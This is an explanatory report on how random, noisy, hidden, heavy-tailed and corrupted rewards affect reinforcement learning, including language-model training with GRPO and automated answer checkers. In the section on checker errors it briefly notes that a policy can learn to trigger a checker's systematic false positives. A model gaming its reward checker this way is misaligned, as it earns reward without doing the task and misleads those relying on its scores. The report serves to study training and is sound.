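# Random and unpredictable rewards in reinforcement learning

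## What makes a reward random or unknowable to an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward). A learning rule then makes actions followed by high rewards more frequent. The reward is the agent's only evidence of which action was right, so what it learns depends on how the reward is produced, including whether chance determines part or all of it.

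The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A language model is itself a policy. Its state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a complete response is a rollout. In many tasks, rewards come late, so agents try to maximize the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward s steps away multiplied by γ^s, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35. The value of a state or an action is the discounted return an agent can expect from it.

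In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that one of the field's basic algorithms converges for an agent that receives "a probabilistic reward" whose mean depends only on the state and the action. A single reward can therefore be unpredictable even though the agent can learn its average. Most of what researchers know about random rewards depends on this distinction.

Suppose button A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while button B gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each press is a complete episode, so discounting doesn't matter, and the best policy is to press A every time. No agent can know the next reward in advance. If it presses each button once, B gives more than A 16% of the time, and the two give the same reward 48% of the time. After ten presses of each, B's total is higher in about 13% of cases, and after a hundred of each, in well under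 1%. The individual rewards are still as random as they were at the start, but the agent has enough data to see the 0.2 gap between the averages.

### Three update rules

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of every action a in every state s. When action a earns reward r and leads to state s′, the rule corrects that one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

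The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the reward the agent got plus what it can now expect, minus what it had predicted. A surprising reward moves the estimate by a fraction α of this difference. Suppose the estimate for button A is at its true value of 0.6 and α = 0.1. A reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.64, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.54. Rewards of 1 are more common, so the two movements cancel on average (0.6 × 0.04 = 0.4 × 0.06) and the estimate fluctuates around 0.6.

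Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The objective, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set it out, is the average reward that the policy earns, and each update moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises it. With a baseline b, the update from one sampled action is

θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where η is the step size, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. A reward above the baseline makes the action just taken more likely, a reward below it makes the action less likely, and a reward equal to it changes nothing. For the two buttons the average effect is easy to work out. If one parameter sets the probability p of pressing A (through the usual logistic function), the expected change in that parameter is η p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.4). The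 baseline has dropped out. It makes individual updates less erratic without altering their average direction, and what remains is the gap. So the thing to ask of any random scheme is what it does to the 0.2.

The third rule belongs to language models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains a second network to supply the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid the expense. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question and scores each one against the others:

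advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, which replaces r − b. A surprising reward has more effect the rarer it is within its group. If one of eight rollouts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful rollout's advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others' is about −0.38. With four successes and four failures, the advantages are plus and minus 1. When all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions on which the rollouts nearly all agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes a proposal to drop the division for this reason, though this also gives less weight to hard questions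 with few correct answers.

GRPO is now closely associated with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced under that name. Earlier practice used a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces it with a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the language model's final answer with a reference. The response earns a fixed reward (usually 1) if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the checker runs tests on the code. The reward arrives only at the end, so a response of several thousand tokens gets one bit of feedback. The reward takes little compute and needs no human rater, but the checker can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives the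 example of a checker that compares strings and so treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

### What "random reward" can mean

Authors use the phrase for at least five different arrangements. A sixth, in which the average reward changes, is often confused with them. The buttons show how they differ.

| What happens to the payments | Average for A | Average for B | The gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
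| Noise around an informative average: the buttons as described | 0.6 | 0.4 | intact |
| Chance flips one payment in five | 0.56 | 0.44 | shrinks to 0.12 |
| Pure noise: a fair coin decides every payment | 0.5 | 0.5 | gone |
| Someone draws the odds at random once, then fixes them | 0.13, for example | 0.87, for example | an arbitrary gap replaces it |
| The buttons pay as before but the agent cannot see it | 0.6 | 0.4 | exists, but concealed |
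| The odds swap every 500 presses | 0.6, then 0.4 | 0.4, then 0.6 | present at any moment, zero in the long run |

How random a reward is to an agent depends partly on what the agent can observe, so a noisy reward need not come from a truly random process. Suppose a lamp is red 60% of the time and green otherwise, and button A pays 1 on red while button B pays 1 on green. An agent that sees the lamp can collect 1 on every press, but an agent that can't see it gets noisy rewards that average 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, from which it can still learn that A pays more often. Theorists study such situations as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent's observations leave out part of what determines the outcome.

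A designer can also add noise to the reward from outside. In *Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot with a bonus b that arrived at random on a share 1 − p of time steps, which turns an average reward of r into r + b(1 − p). If a bonus of 1 lands on half of all presses, whichever button the agent chooses, both averages rise equally, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1.1 and 0.9, so the gap between them stays the same. If a penalty of 1 lands on a random fifth of the presses of A and never on B, A's average falls to 0.4, the same as B's.

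Flipped rewards are the usual model of an unreliable checker. A false positive pays for a wrong response and a false negative withholds payment for a correct one. Gupta and Joshi write the average reward after flipping as

(false positive rate) + (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate) × (correct reward)

The first term is the same for every action, so a baseline removes it. The second term multiplies the gap by J, the signal strength. With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6 and the buttons' gap falls from 0.2 to 0.12. If the rates add up to 1, the gap disappears, and if they add up to more than 1, B looks better than A. J varies a good deal among checkers in use. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, the survey cites a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language model acting as checker with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.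 If these errors fell at random, they would shrink the buttons' gap to about 0.18 and 0.10, respectively.

In the survey, errors occur "at random" only if their probability depends on whether the response is correct and on nothing else about the question or the response. A checker that rejects every "0.5" when the reference has "1/2" makes a systematic error. A policy can learn to avoid such errors, and it can also learn to trigger systematic false positives. When injecting random errors, some experimenters decide separately for each rollout whether to flip its reward. Others flip the rewards of all rollouts for an affected question, so sampling more rollouts for that question does not average out the error.

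An agent can learn nothing about the task from a reward that is pure noise. Chen and colleagues define a random reward as the toss of a fair coin, independent of both the question and the response. A coin that gave a reward 90% of the time would be equally uninformative, since the reward would still not depend on behaviour. Pure noise is one kind of spurious reward, a term used in the literature since 2025 for rewards with little, no or even negative correlation with correctness.

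An uninformative reward still produces updates. In a GRPO group of eight, a fair coin gives all eight rollouts the same reward in only one of 128 groups on average. In the other 127, the advantages are of ordinary size and the model's parameters change, partly because dividing by the standard deviation scales chance differences in reward up to the same size as real ones. A perfect checker, by contrast, produces no update on a question the model always fails. Chen and colleagues prove that the advantages under a fair coin are symmetrical around zero, so the updates cancel in expectation. Much of the current dispute is about whether they also cancel in a real training run, which has a finite number of steps and uses clipping (a cap on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability).

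A reward function that is drawn at random once and then fixed is also called random, but it is a different case. Suppose a designer randomly picks each button's chance of reward before training and gets 0.13 for A and 0.87 for B. Because these chances are set before the agent's first press, the agent faces an ordinary task with a large, stable gap between the buttons, and will learn to press B quite easily. What it learns may be useless to anyone, but the update rules work the same way whether the goal is arbitrary or sensible.

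A hidden reward exists and defines success, but the agent observes it only sometimes or never. If a display shows the payment on one press in ten, chosen at random, the average of the payments shown is still 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but the agent needs ten times as many presses to see the same number of payments. A missing reward is no evidence for or against an action, but software that stores it as zero counts it against the action and lowers the averages to 0.06 and 0.04. If the display shows A's payments half the time and B's always, the same software records averages of 0.3 and 0.4, and the agent learns to prefer the wrong button. If the display never shows a payment, the buttons' average payments still differ by 0.2, but no rule that learns from payments can detect the difference.

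A reward's average can also change over time. Suppose buttons A and B swap odds every 500 presses, so that one is always better than the other by 0.2. An agent that averages its whole history will eventually estimate both at about 0.5. Q-learning with a constant learning rate α of 0.1 gives recent rewards enough weight to follow the swaps. After a swap, the estimate for a button closes 90% of the distance to the new average within 22 presses of that button. But the estimate never settles, and typically strays about 0.11 from its target, more than half the gap the agent has to detect. Watkins and Dayan exclude this case by assuming that the mean reward depends on the state and action but not on time.

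### Why designers randomise rewards on purpose

Designers would often remove random rewards if they could, but some add them deliberately, for example to encourage exploration. An agent that happens to get a reward of 1 the first time it presses B may keep pressing B and never learn what A gives. A bonus unrelated to the task can push it to try something else. Chen and colleagues point to work on exploration bonuses that are spurious with respect to the true objective but lead agents to real rewards. They also mention potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy.

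Another motive for making rewards random is robustness. Vargas and colleagues suggest that random bonuses during training could keep an agent from fitting one reward function too closely, much as random variation in a simulated scene helps a robot cope with a real one. They did not set out to test this, and their evidence on random bonuses in general is limited to one simulated environment, with a single random seed for all the training runs.

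They also chose bonuses at random so that the agent could not learn the pattern and exploit it. This keeps the agent from learning when a bonus will arrive, but not from learning the average bonus. Their robot receives −1 for each time step on which it has not reached the goal and 0 once it has. A random bonus of 1 on half of the failing steps raises the average reward per failing step from −1 to −0.5, and a learning rule will respond to that change however irregularly the bonuses arrive.

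The newest use of random rewards is to diagnose what a language model can already nearly do. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by training models on coin-toss rewards. Researchers normally probe a model by training a small classifier on its internal states with labelled examples. When the classifier succeeds, they cannot be sure whether the knowledge was already in the model or the classifier learned it from the labels. Coin-toss rewards contain no labels, so any improvement has to come from the task information in the prompt's questions and instructions, the model's earlier training, or the update rule itself.

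## When does an agent still learn the right behaviour from noisy rewards?

Noise that averages to zero doesn't change which policy is best. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of max Q*(s′, a′))

The optimal values depend on the reward's distribution only through its mean, R(s, a). Noise with mean zero for every action in every state therefore leaves the optimal values and the best policy unchanged, even if it is large, and even if it is larger for some actions than for others.

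*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) shows more generally that Q-learning on disturbed rewards converges to the optimal values of a different task, whose expected rewards are the averages of what the agent observes. Disturbances with a non-zero mean are therefore harmless only if the same actions are still best under the new averages.

### What the convergence proofs require

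The proof by Watkins and Dayan covers bounded rewards and estimates kept in a look-up table. Two later proofs connected Q-learning to stochastic approximation, the theory of finding an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, replaced bounded rewards with the weaker requirement of finite variance. The agent must also try every action in every state without end, and the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … that it uses on successive tries of an action must satisfy

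α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

If an agent never stops trying every action, an unlucky start can't mislead it permanently. Suppose instead that an agent presses buttons A and B once each, then always presses the one with the higher average reward so far. In the 16% of cases where only B gives a reward, A's average stays at 0 and B's stays above 0, so the agent never presses A again and never finds out that A is better. Tsitsiklis's proof covers agents that use past rewards to decide what to try next, as most practical agents do. He points out that Watkins and Dayan's proof had implicitly excluded them.

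The learning rates need an infinite sum so that learning doesn't stop short of the true value. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64, and the starting estimate never loses more than half its weight. If the true value of A is 0.6, an estimate that starts at 0 ends up at 0.3 on average.

The noise dies out because the squared learning rates have a finite sum and the noise has finite variance. Each reward's noise is multiplied by α when it enters the estimate, so it adds α² times the noise variance to the estimate's variance. If these contributions have a finite total, the sum of those still to come shrinks to zero and the estimate settles. Learning rates of 1/k on the k-th try meet both conditions on the learning rate and amount to taking a plain average. Rates of 1/√k fail because their squares are 1/k, whose sum is infinite.

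Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, consider learning rates proportional to 1/k^ξ and noise with a finite p-th moment, meaning that the average of |noise|^p is finite. They prove convergence when ξ is above 1/p and at most 1, and they construct noise for which any smaller ξ fails. Finite variance is the case p = 2, which gives the classical requirement that ξ exceed 1/2. This requirement is stricter than necessary when all moments are finite, as they are for buttons that pay 0 or 1, because any ξ above 0 and up to 1 then works.

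### The price in data

These theorems concern the limit, and an agent with a limited number of trials can still get the ranking wrong. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the agent tries each of two actions n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Setting the gap Δ between the true averages equal to two standard errors gives

n = 8σ²/Δ²

When two actions' mean rewards differ by 0.1, the number of trials per action needed to reduce the chance of ranking them the wrong way round to about 2% is 800 times the noise variance. That is 8 trials per action when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 200 when it is 0.5 and 800 when it is 1. Ten times the noise, or a gap one tenth the size, requires 100 times as many trials.

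The two buttons' average rewards differ by 0.2, and the variance is 0.24, so the agent needs to press each button about 48 times. Randomly flipping one reward in five shrinks the difference to 0.12 and raises the number of presses needed to about 137 for each button.

Tasks with many steps cost more, because errors in later values feed back into earlier ones. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, analyse a variant of Q-learning whose guarantee, when all rewards are genuine, matches earlier ones for the ordinary algorithm. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error after T steps is at most proportional to

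σ / (λ^1.5 (1 − γ)^2.5 √T)

where λ is the share of steps that the agent spends on the action and state it visits least, and σ stands for the scale of the rewards and their noise. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 316. This is a worst-case guarantee and its dependence on γ may be loose, so a typical run could need much less data than the formula implies.

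### Why use a learning rate that never settles?

Many practitioners keep the learning rate constant, which violates the condition on the squares. For a single action with no later rewards, the Q-learning rule reduces to

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

Let V be the variance of the estimate after many updates. One more update must leave it unchanged, so V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², which gives

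V = σ² × α/(2 − α)

More data never removes the noise from an estimate with a constant learning rate α. The estimate's variance settles at ασ²/(2 − α), where σ² is the variance of a single reward. An average of n rewards has variance σ²/n, so the estimate is only as precise as an average of (2 − α)/α rewards. At α = 0.1 that is 19 rewards, too few to separate the two buttons reliably. At α = 0.04 it is 49, which is just enough.

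A constant step size helps when rewards change over time, as they do when the buttons swap odds every 500 presses. A plain average over n presses under the old odds needs another n presses to move halfway to the new value, so the agent adapts more slowly the longer it runs. With α = 0.04, the estimate always closes 90% of the gap to the new value within 57 presses, which is fast enough for those swaps.

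Sometimes no constant learning rate is good enough. If the gap were 0.1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the agent would need an α of about 0.0025 to tell the buttons apart. It would then take more than 900 presses to close 90% of the distance, and the odds would have swapped again by then.

### Heavy-tailed and corrupted rewards

Some rewards have no finite variance. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) gives volatile asset returns, the value of sales from online advertising and delays in communication networks as examples of heavy tails. A reward that exceeds any x above 1 with probability x^−1.5, for instance, has a mean of 3 but infinite variance. One reward in a thousand is above 100, and about one in 32,000 is above 1,000. A single reward of 1,000 in a thousand trials adds 1 to the average.

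The agent can still learn from such rewards, since the result of Nguyen and colleagues covers any p above 1. For this example the result requires ξ above 2/3, so a plain average still converges, though unreliably. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) compares the plain average with the truncated mean, which cuts off extreme values, and the median of means, which splits the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages.

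The difference shows up when the agent needs to be very sure. Suppose we know only that the noise has finite variance σ², and the agent wants at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error larger than some margin. The margin it can guarantee is 100σ/√n with the plain average of n rewards, and a constant times 3σ/√n with either of the two robust estimators.

Taking the median of the individual rewards would be simpler, but it can reverse the ranking of actions. An action that gives a reward of 100 on one press in fifty, and 0 otherwise, has a mean of 2 and a median of 0, so it would look worse than an action that always gives 1. Truncation also removes genuine rare rewards, so it carries a milder form of the same risk. Researchers usually loosen the cut-off as data accumulates.

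Recent work has extended these methods from single choices to tasks with many steps. *Quantile of Means* (2026) extends a guarantee for bounded losses (negative rewards) to unbounded, non-negative losses with finite variance, and the bound worsens only by a constant factor. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) also handles infinite variance, by capping the size of each update and adjusting the cap during training. In its more favourable case, making the error tolerance ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples if the variance is finite, and a hundred times as many if only moments up to order 1.5 are finite.

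Some noise is even more extreme and has no mean. With Cauchy noise, the usual example, the average of a million draws is as widely spread as a single draw. Expected reward is then undefined, so "the best action" needs a new definition. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) covers noise that is symmetric around a centre. Its estimator takes the median of each block of rewards and then averages the medians.

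Corrupted rewards also appear to an agent as rare outliers, but they can shift the mean. In an example from Maity and Mitra's 2024 paper, two actions pay +1 and −1 (the paper uses a general amount d). An attacker replaces the first reward with −200 and the second with +200 1% of the time, so the observed averages become −1.01 and +1.01. Q-learning still meets every condition for convergence, but it converges to the wrong action.

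The 2025 paper extends this remedy to agents that see one state and action at a time. The method keeps all past rewards for each action in each state. It uses half of them to decide which values count as extreme, then averages the other half with the extremes cut off. A second check discards the average if it is outside a plausible range. If a share ε of the rewards is corrupt, the error falls as 1/√T until it reaches a floor proportional to σ√ε, which doesn't depend on the size of the attacker's numbers.

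No algorithm can remove this floor. Maity and Mitra construct two tasks with different optimal values whose observed rewards, after corruption, have exactly the same distribution, so no amount of data can separate them. Because the floor scales with the square root of the corrupt share, even a small share has a large effect. Corrupting 1% of rewards gives a floor proportional to 0.1σ, and reducing that tenfold requires cutting the corrupt share to 0.01%. The floor depends on σ because ordinary noise makes corrupt rewards harder to distinguish from genuine ones. If the genuine rewards had no noise, the median of the observations would recover them exactly, as long as fewer than half were corrupt.

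The method needs an upper limit on ε in advance, which a designer may not have. It also assumes that the agent observes its next state correctly. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) does not need the second assumption. Its algorithm collects data over a long stretch before each update. When only the rewards are corrupt, its error floor matches the theoretical minimum.

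### Neural networks in place of tables

All the convergence results for Q-learning so far apply to tables, and Watkins and Dayan warned that the algorithm may not converge correctly with other representations. In a table, noise in one reward at first affects only one entry. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, which then serve as targets for further updates. The maximum in the Q-learning target also tends to select estimates that noise has raised.

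One practical remedy for noisy rewards is to learn the average reward separately. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an extra network to predict the reward and used its prediction, instead of the sampled reward, to update the value function. When values are stored in a table, the prediction is the average of N past rewards, which divides the variance of the reward term by N. Reward noise then no longer keeps the error above a fixed level, even at a high learning rate. Noise from random transitions between states remains, and an average over all past rewards will adapt slowly if the rewards drift.

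Experiments tested the idea with PPO on four simulated robot tasks, using ten random seeds for each. The baseline was whichever did better, ordinary PPO or a version whose value network also learned to predict rewards. Scores are the improvement over that baseline, as a percentage of the baseline's improvement over a random policy.

| Disturbance to the reward | Average gain from reward estimation |
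|---|---|
| None | −7.6% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 29% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.4 | 176% |
| Random value replaces 10% of rewards | 84% |
| Random value replaces 40% of rewards | 557% |

Every task improved at every level of added noise, but the largest figures are misleading. HalfCheetah gained 2,044% in the last row, while the other three tasks averaged about 62%. The measure also divides each gain by the baseline's lead over a random policy, which inflates the gain when noise reduces the baseline to near-random performance. Without added noise, performance got worse on all four tasks. An estimator has errors of its own, and it can be systematically wrong if it lacks an input that the reward depends on. For some of these robots, for instance, the reward includes a penalty for large forces, which a network that sees only the state may not be able to predict.

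Theory for flexible function approximators has advanced furthest in contextual bandits, where the agent sees a situation, acts once and gets a reward. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses another robust estimator of the mean in this setting. Its bound on the reward the agent forgoes depends on the variance of the rewards but only logarithmically on their range, so a rare but enormous possible reward barely weakens the guarantee. The result doesn't settle what happens in deep Q-learning, because contextual bandits have no later values through which errors could spread.

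### Rewards with no stable average

If the average reward keeps changing, there may be no fixed set of values to converge to. Theorists then judge an agent by its regret, which is the total reward from always taking the single action that was best in hindsight, minus the agent's total reward. An agent learns successfully in this sense if its regret per step shrinks towards zero. In the strictest version of this problem, an adversary chooses the rewards.

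An agent has to randomise its choices against an adversary that sets the rewards. If the agent uses a deterministic rule to choose between two buttons and the adversary knows the rule, the adversary can always put 0 on the button the agent is about to press and 1 on the other. After T presses the agent has earned nothing, while the rewards placed on at least one of the buttons add up to T/2 or more. Q-learning that always picks the highest estimate is vulnerable to this attack.

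EXP3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") is a standard solution for rewards between 0 and 1. It keeps a weight for each of K actions, all equal at the start, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After an action with probability p earns reward r, EXP3 estimates the action's loss as (1 − r)/p and multiplies its weight by e^(−η(1 − r)/p), where η is a learning rate. The other weights stay the same.

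Dividing by p corrects for how rarely the algorithm sees an action. An action with probability 0.1 yields information on one step in ten, and its estimated loss is then ten times the observed one, so the average over the algorithm's own random choices is right. This requires no assumption about how the rewards arise. The standard analysis gives

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2

The first term accounts for shifting weight from an even spread to the best action, and the second for the noise in the estimated losses. The best choice of η makes the total √(2KT ln K). With two buttons, that is about 167 over 10,000 presses (0.017 per press) and about 1,665 over a million presses (0.0017 per press). The bound holds for any sequence of rewards that the adversary fixes in advance.

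However, this guarantee only compares EXP3 with pressing the same button every time, which is a modest standard. If the two buttons swap odds every 500 presses, sticking with either one yields a total reward of about 5,000 over 10,000 presses, while always pressing whichever is currently better would yield about 6,000. EXP3 guarantees roughly 4,833. Q-learning with a well-chosen constant learning rate and some continued exploration could do better than that here, but it has no comparable guarantee if the swaps follow a less favourable pattern.

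Preparing for an adversary makes learning less efficient when there isn't one. With stable average rewards, good algorithms can keep regret growing only as fast as log T, compared with √T in the adversarial case. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that achieves both kinds of guarantee in tasks with many steps, without being told which case it faces. The algorithm skips losses above a growing threshold and compensates for the resulting bias.

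The adversarial guarantee grows as T^(1/p) when only the p-th moment is finite, for p between 1 and 2. Over 10,000 episodes, T^(1/p) is 100 for p = 2 and about 464 for p = 1.5, before constants that depend on the size of the task. The log T guarantee assumes that the algorithm already has the probabilities of moving between states. If it must learn them too, the guarantee weakens to (log T)² and needs an extra condition on the losses. In the version with known probabilities, the designer must also supply p and a bound on the p-th moment, which is hard to estimate from data when the most informative observations are the rarest.

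## Do agents favour or avoid actions with unpredictable rewards?

Agents can favour or avoid actions with unpredictable rewards, even when the noise averages to zero. Q-learning tends to overvalue actions that lead to a choice among several noisy options. Agents that choose which actions to try tend to abandon a noisy action after a series of unusually low rewards, which leaves their estimate of its value too low. Both errors eventually fade if the agent meets the conditions for convergence, but they can largely determine its behaviour in a run of realistic length.

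### Overvaluation from taking the maximum

The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate in the next state. That estimate is often the highest because its error is positive, so on average it exceeds the true value of the best action. Suppose several actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With two actions, the expected maximum is half the average distance between the estimates, or 1/√π, which is about 0.56. With ten actions, it is about 1.54. Similarly, if an agent presses buttons A and B once each, the higher result is 1 unless both presses fail, so it averages 0.76, although the better button is worth only 0.6.

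The bias starts to affect behaviour when the maximum feeds into the value of an earlier action. Suppose an agent can leave with a reward of 0 or enter a room with ten buttons, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Leaving is better, but after n presses of each button, the highest of the ten averages is expected to be −0.1 + 1.54/√n, which stays above 0 until n reaches about 237. The agent needs nearly 2,400 presses in total before the room stops looking better than leaving. *ADDQ* (2025) proves for a similar task that the overestimate after n episodes is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, so halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better than the rest, because luck then rarely changes which estimate is highest. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found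 this smaller bias in simulations.

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) used a simulation of roulette to show how large the effect can get. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. Each trial updated the values of all 171 actions, with a discount factor of 0.95. After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, they were between $9.58 and $9.64.

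The errors are this large because each overestimate becomes part of the next target. If the maximum is always too high by b, the estimated values rise by γb/(1 − γ), which is 19b here. The errors also fade very slowly. With a learning rate of 1/n, and ignoring new noise, an error shared by all the bets shrinks in proportion to n^−0.05, so halving it takes about a million times as many trials. Q-learning does converge in this game, but getting close to the correct values would take more trials than a person could play in a lifetime.

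Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, keeps two tables of estimates and updates one of them, chosen at random, at each step. When it updates table A, it uses A to select the best next action a* and table B to value it:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

If lucky rewards make A overestimate an action, the algorithm can still select that action, but the error no longer inflates the action's value, because B learned from different experience. In the roulette game, double Q-learning converged much faster and did not noticeably underestimate the value of the bets.

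Double Q-learning can underestimate when the actions differ in value. For example, say button A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and button B pays 1 with probability 0.4. If an agent presses each once, selects the one that paid more (tossing a coin for ties), and estimates its value from a fresh press, it will select A 60% of the time. Its average estimate is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is below A's true value of 0.6. Each of double Q-learning's two tables also receives only half the updates, although the agent can use both to choose actions. In a small grid world where each step earned −12 or +10 at random, double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer than Q-learning's to the correct value of 0.36.

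Neural networks make estimation errors, so overestimation can occur even with deterministic rewards. The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a network in place of the table. Double DQN selects actions with the current network and estimates their values with an older copy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this reduced overestimation by a factor of 3 to 5 on 49 Atari games and raised median performance by 20%. But a network and its older copy tend to make similar errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Nagarajan, White and Machado instead trained two value functions on separately drawn batches of data. Their method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games and reduced overestimation further, but it ran 11% slower. Another common remedy, clipped double Q-learning, uses the lower of two estimates, which replaces overestimation with milder underestimation.

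### Avoidance after bad luck

Now suppose a safe button always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. An agent presses each once, then always presses the one with the higher average so far, staying with the risky button if they tie. It leaves the risky button as soon as failures outnumber successes. This eventually happens with probability 0.4/0.6, so two thirds of such agents end up permanently on the safe button, which has the lower expected reward.

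If the risky button gave a reward only 40% of the time, the agent would also stop pressing it, after five presses on average. An agent that overrates the risky button keeps pressing it and soon gets the data to correct itself, but one that underrates it stops pressing and gets no more data.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They proposed it as an alternative to explaining risk aversion and resistance to change by people's character. Repeating what has worked is enough to bias a learner against risky and novel options. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but the learner then stays longer with options that really are poor.

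A learner can underestimate an option without abandoning it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. Raising the standard deviation to 5 makes the bias five times as large. A learner that takes more samples after a bad start than after a good one gets a positive bias instead.

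Better statistical inference only partly solves the problem. Denrell shows that an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives small samples less weight, has no bias on average. But if the rewards and the learner's prior beliefs are normally distributed, and good early results lead to more sampling, most such learners still end up with estimates below the prior average, and a minority with large overestimates offsets them.

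Economists and biologists usually explain risk aversion with a curved utility function, in which each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) produced risk aversion in simulated bees without such a curve. They evolved the bees for 500 generations, selecting them only for the nectar they gathered, then offered them flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time. The bees consistently preferred the constant flowers, even when they had evolved in a world with no variable flowers. Real bumblebees had behaved similarly in an earlier experiment, making about 85% of their visits to constant flowers when both types gave the same average.

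Niv and colleagues prove that, under a simple learning rule like the one in this report's first section, the variable flower gets fewer than half the visits at any learning rate, and fewer still as the rate rises. The evolved bees had a learning rate of about 0.8. At that rate, a bee's estimate for the variable flower is above 0.5 only if its last visit there was rewarded. If the bee chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks the flower with the higher estimate, its estimate for the variable flower will be low 95% of the time, and it will make only 9.5% of its visits there. The high learning rate still helped the bees because the two types of flower swapped rewards partway through each bee's life.

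Agents that use a plain average of past rewards can also learn to avoid unpredictable ones. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) shows this for ε-greedy, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest average except for a share ε of random choices. In the paper, ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring. If one action has a constant reward and another has a symmetric random reward with the same mean, the probability of choosing the constant action approaches 1. While the risky action's average is above the constant reward, the agent chooses that action often, so the average changes quickly. Once the average falls below the constant reward, the agent tries the risky action only when exploring, so the average stays low for longer.

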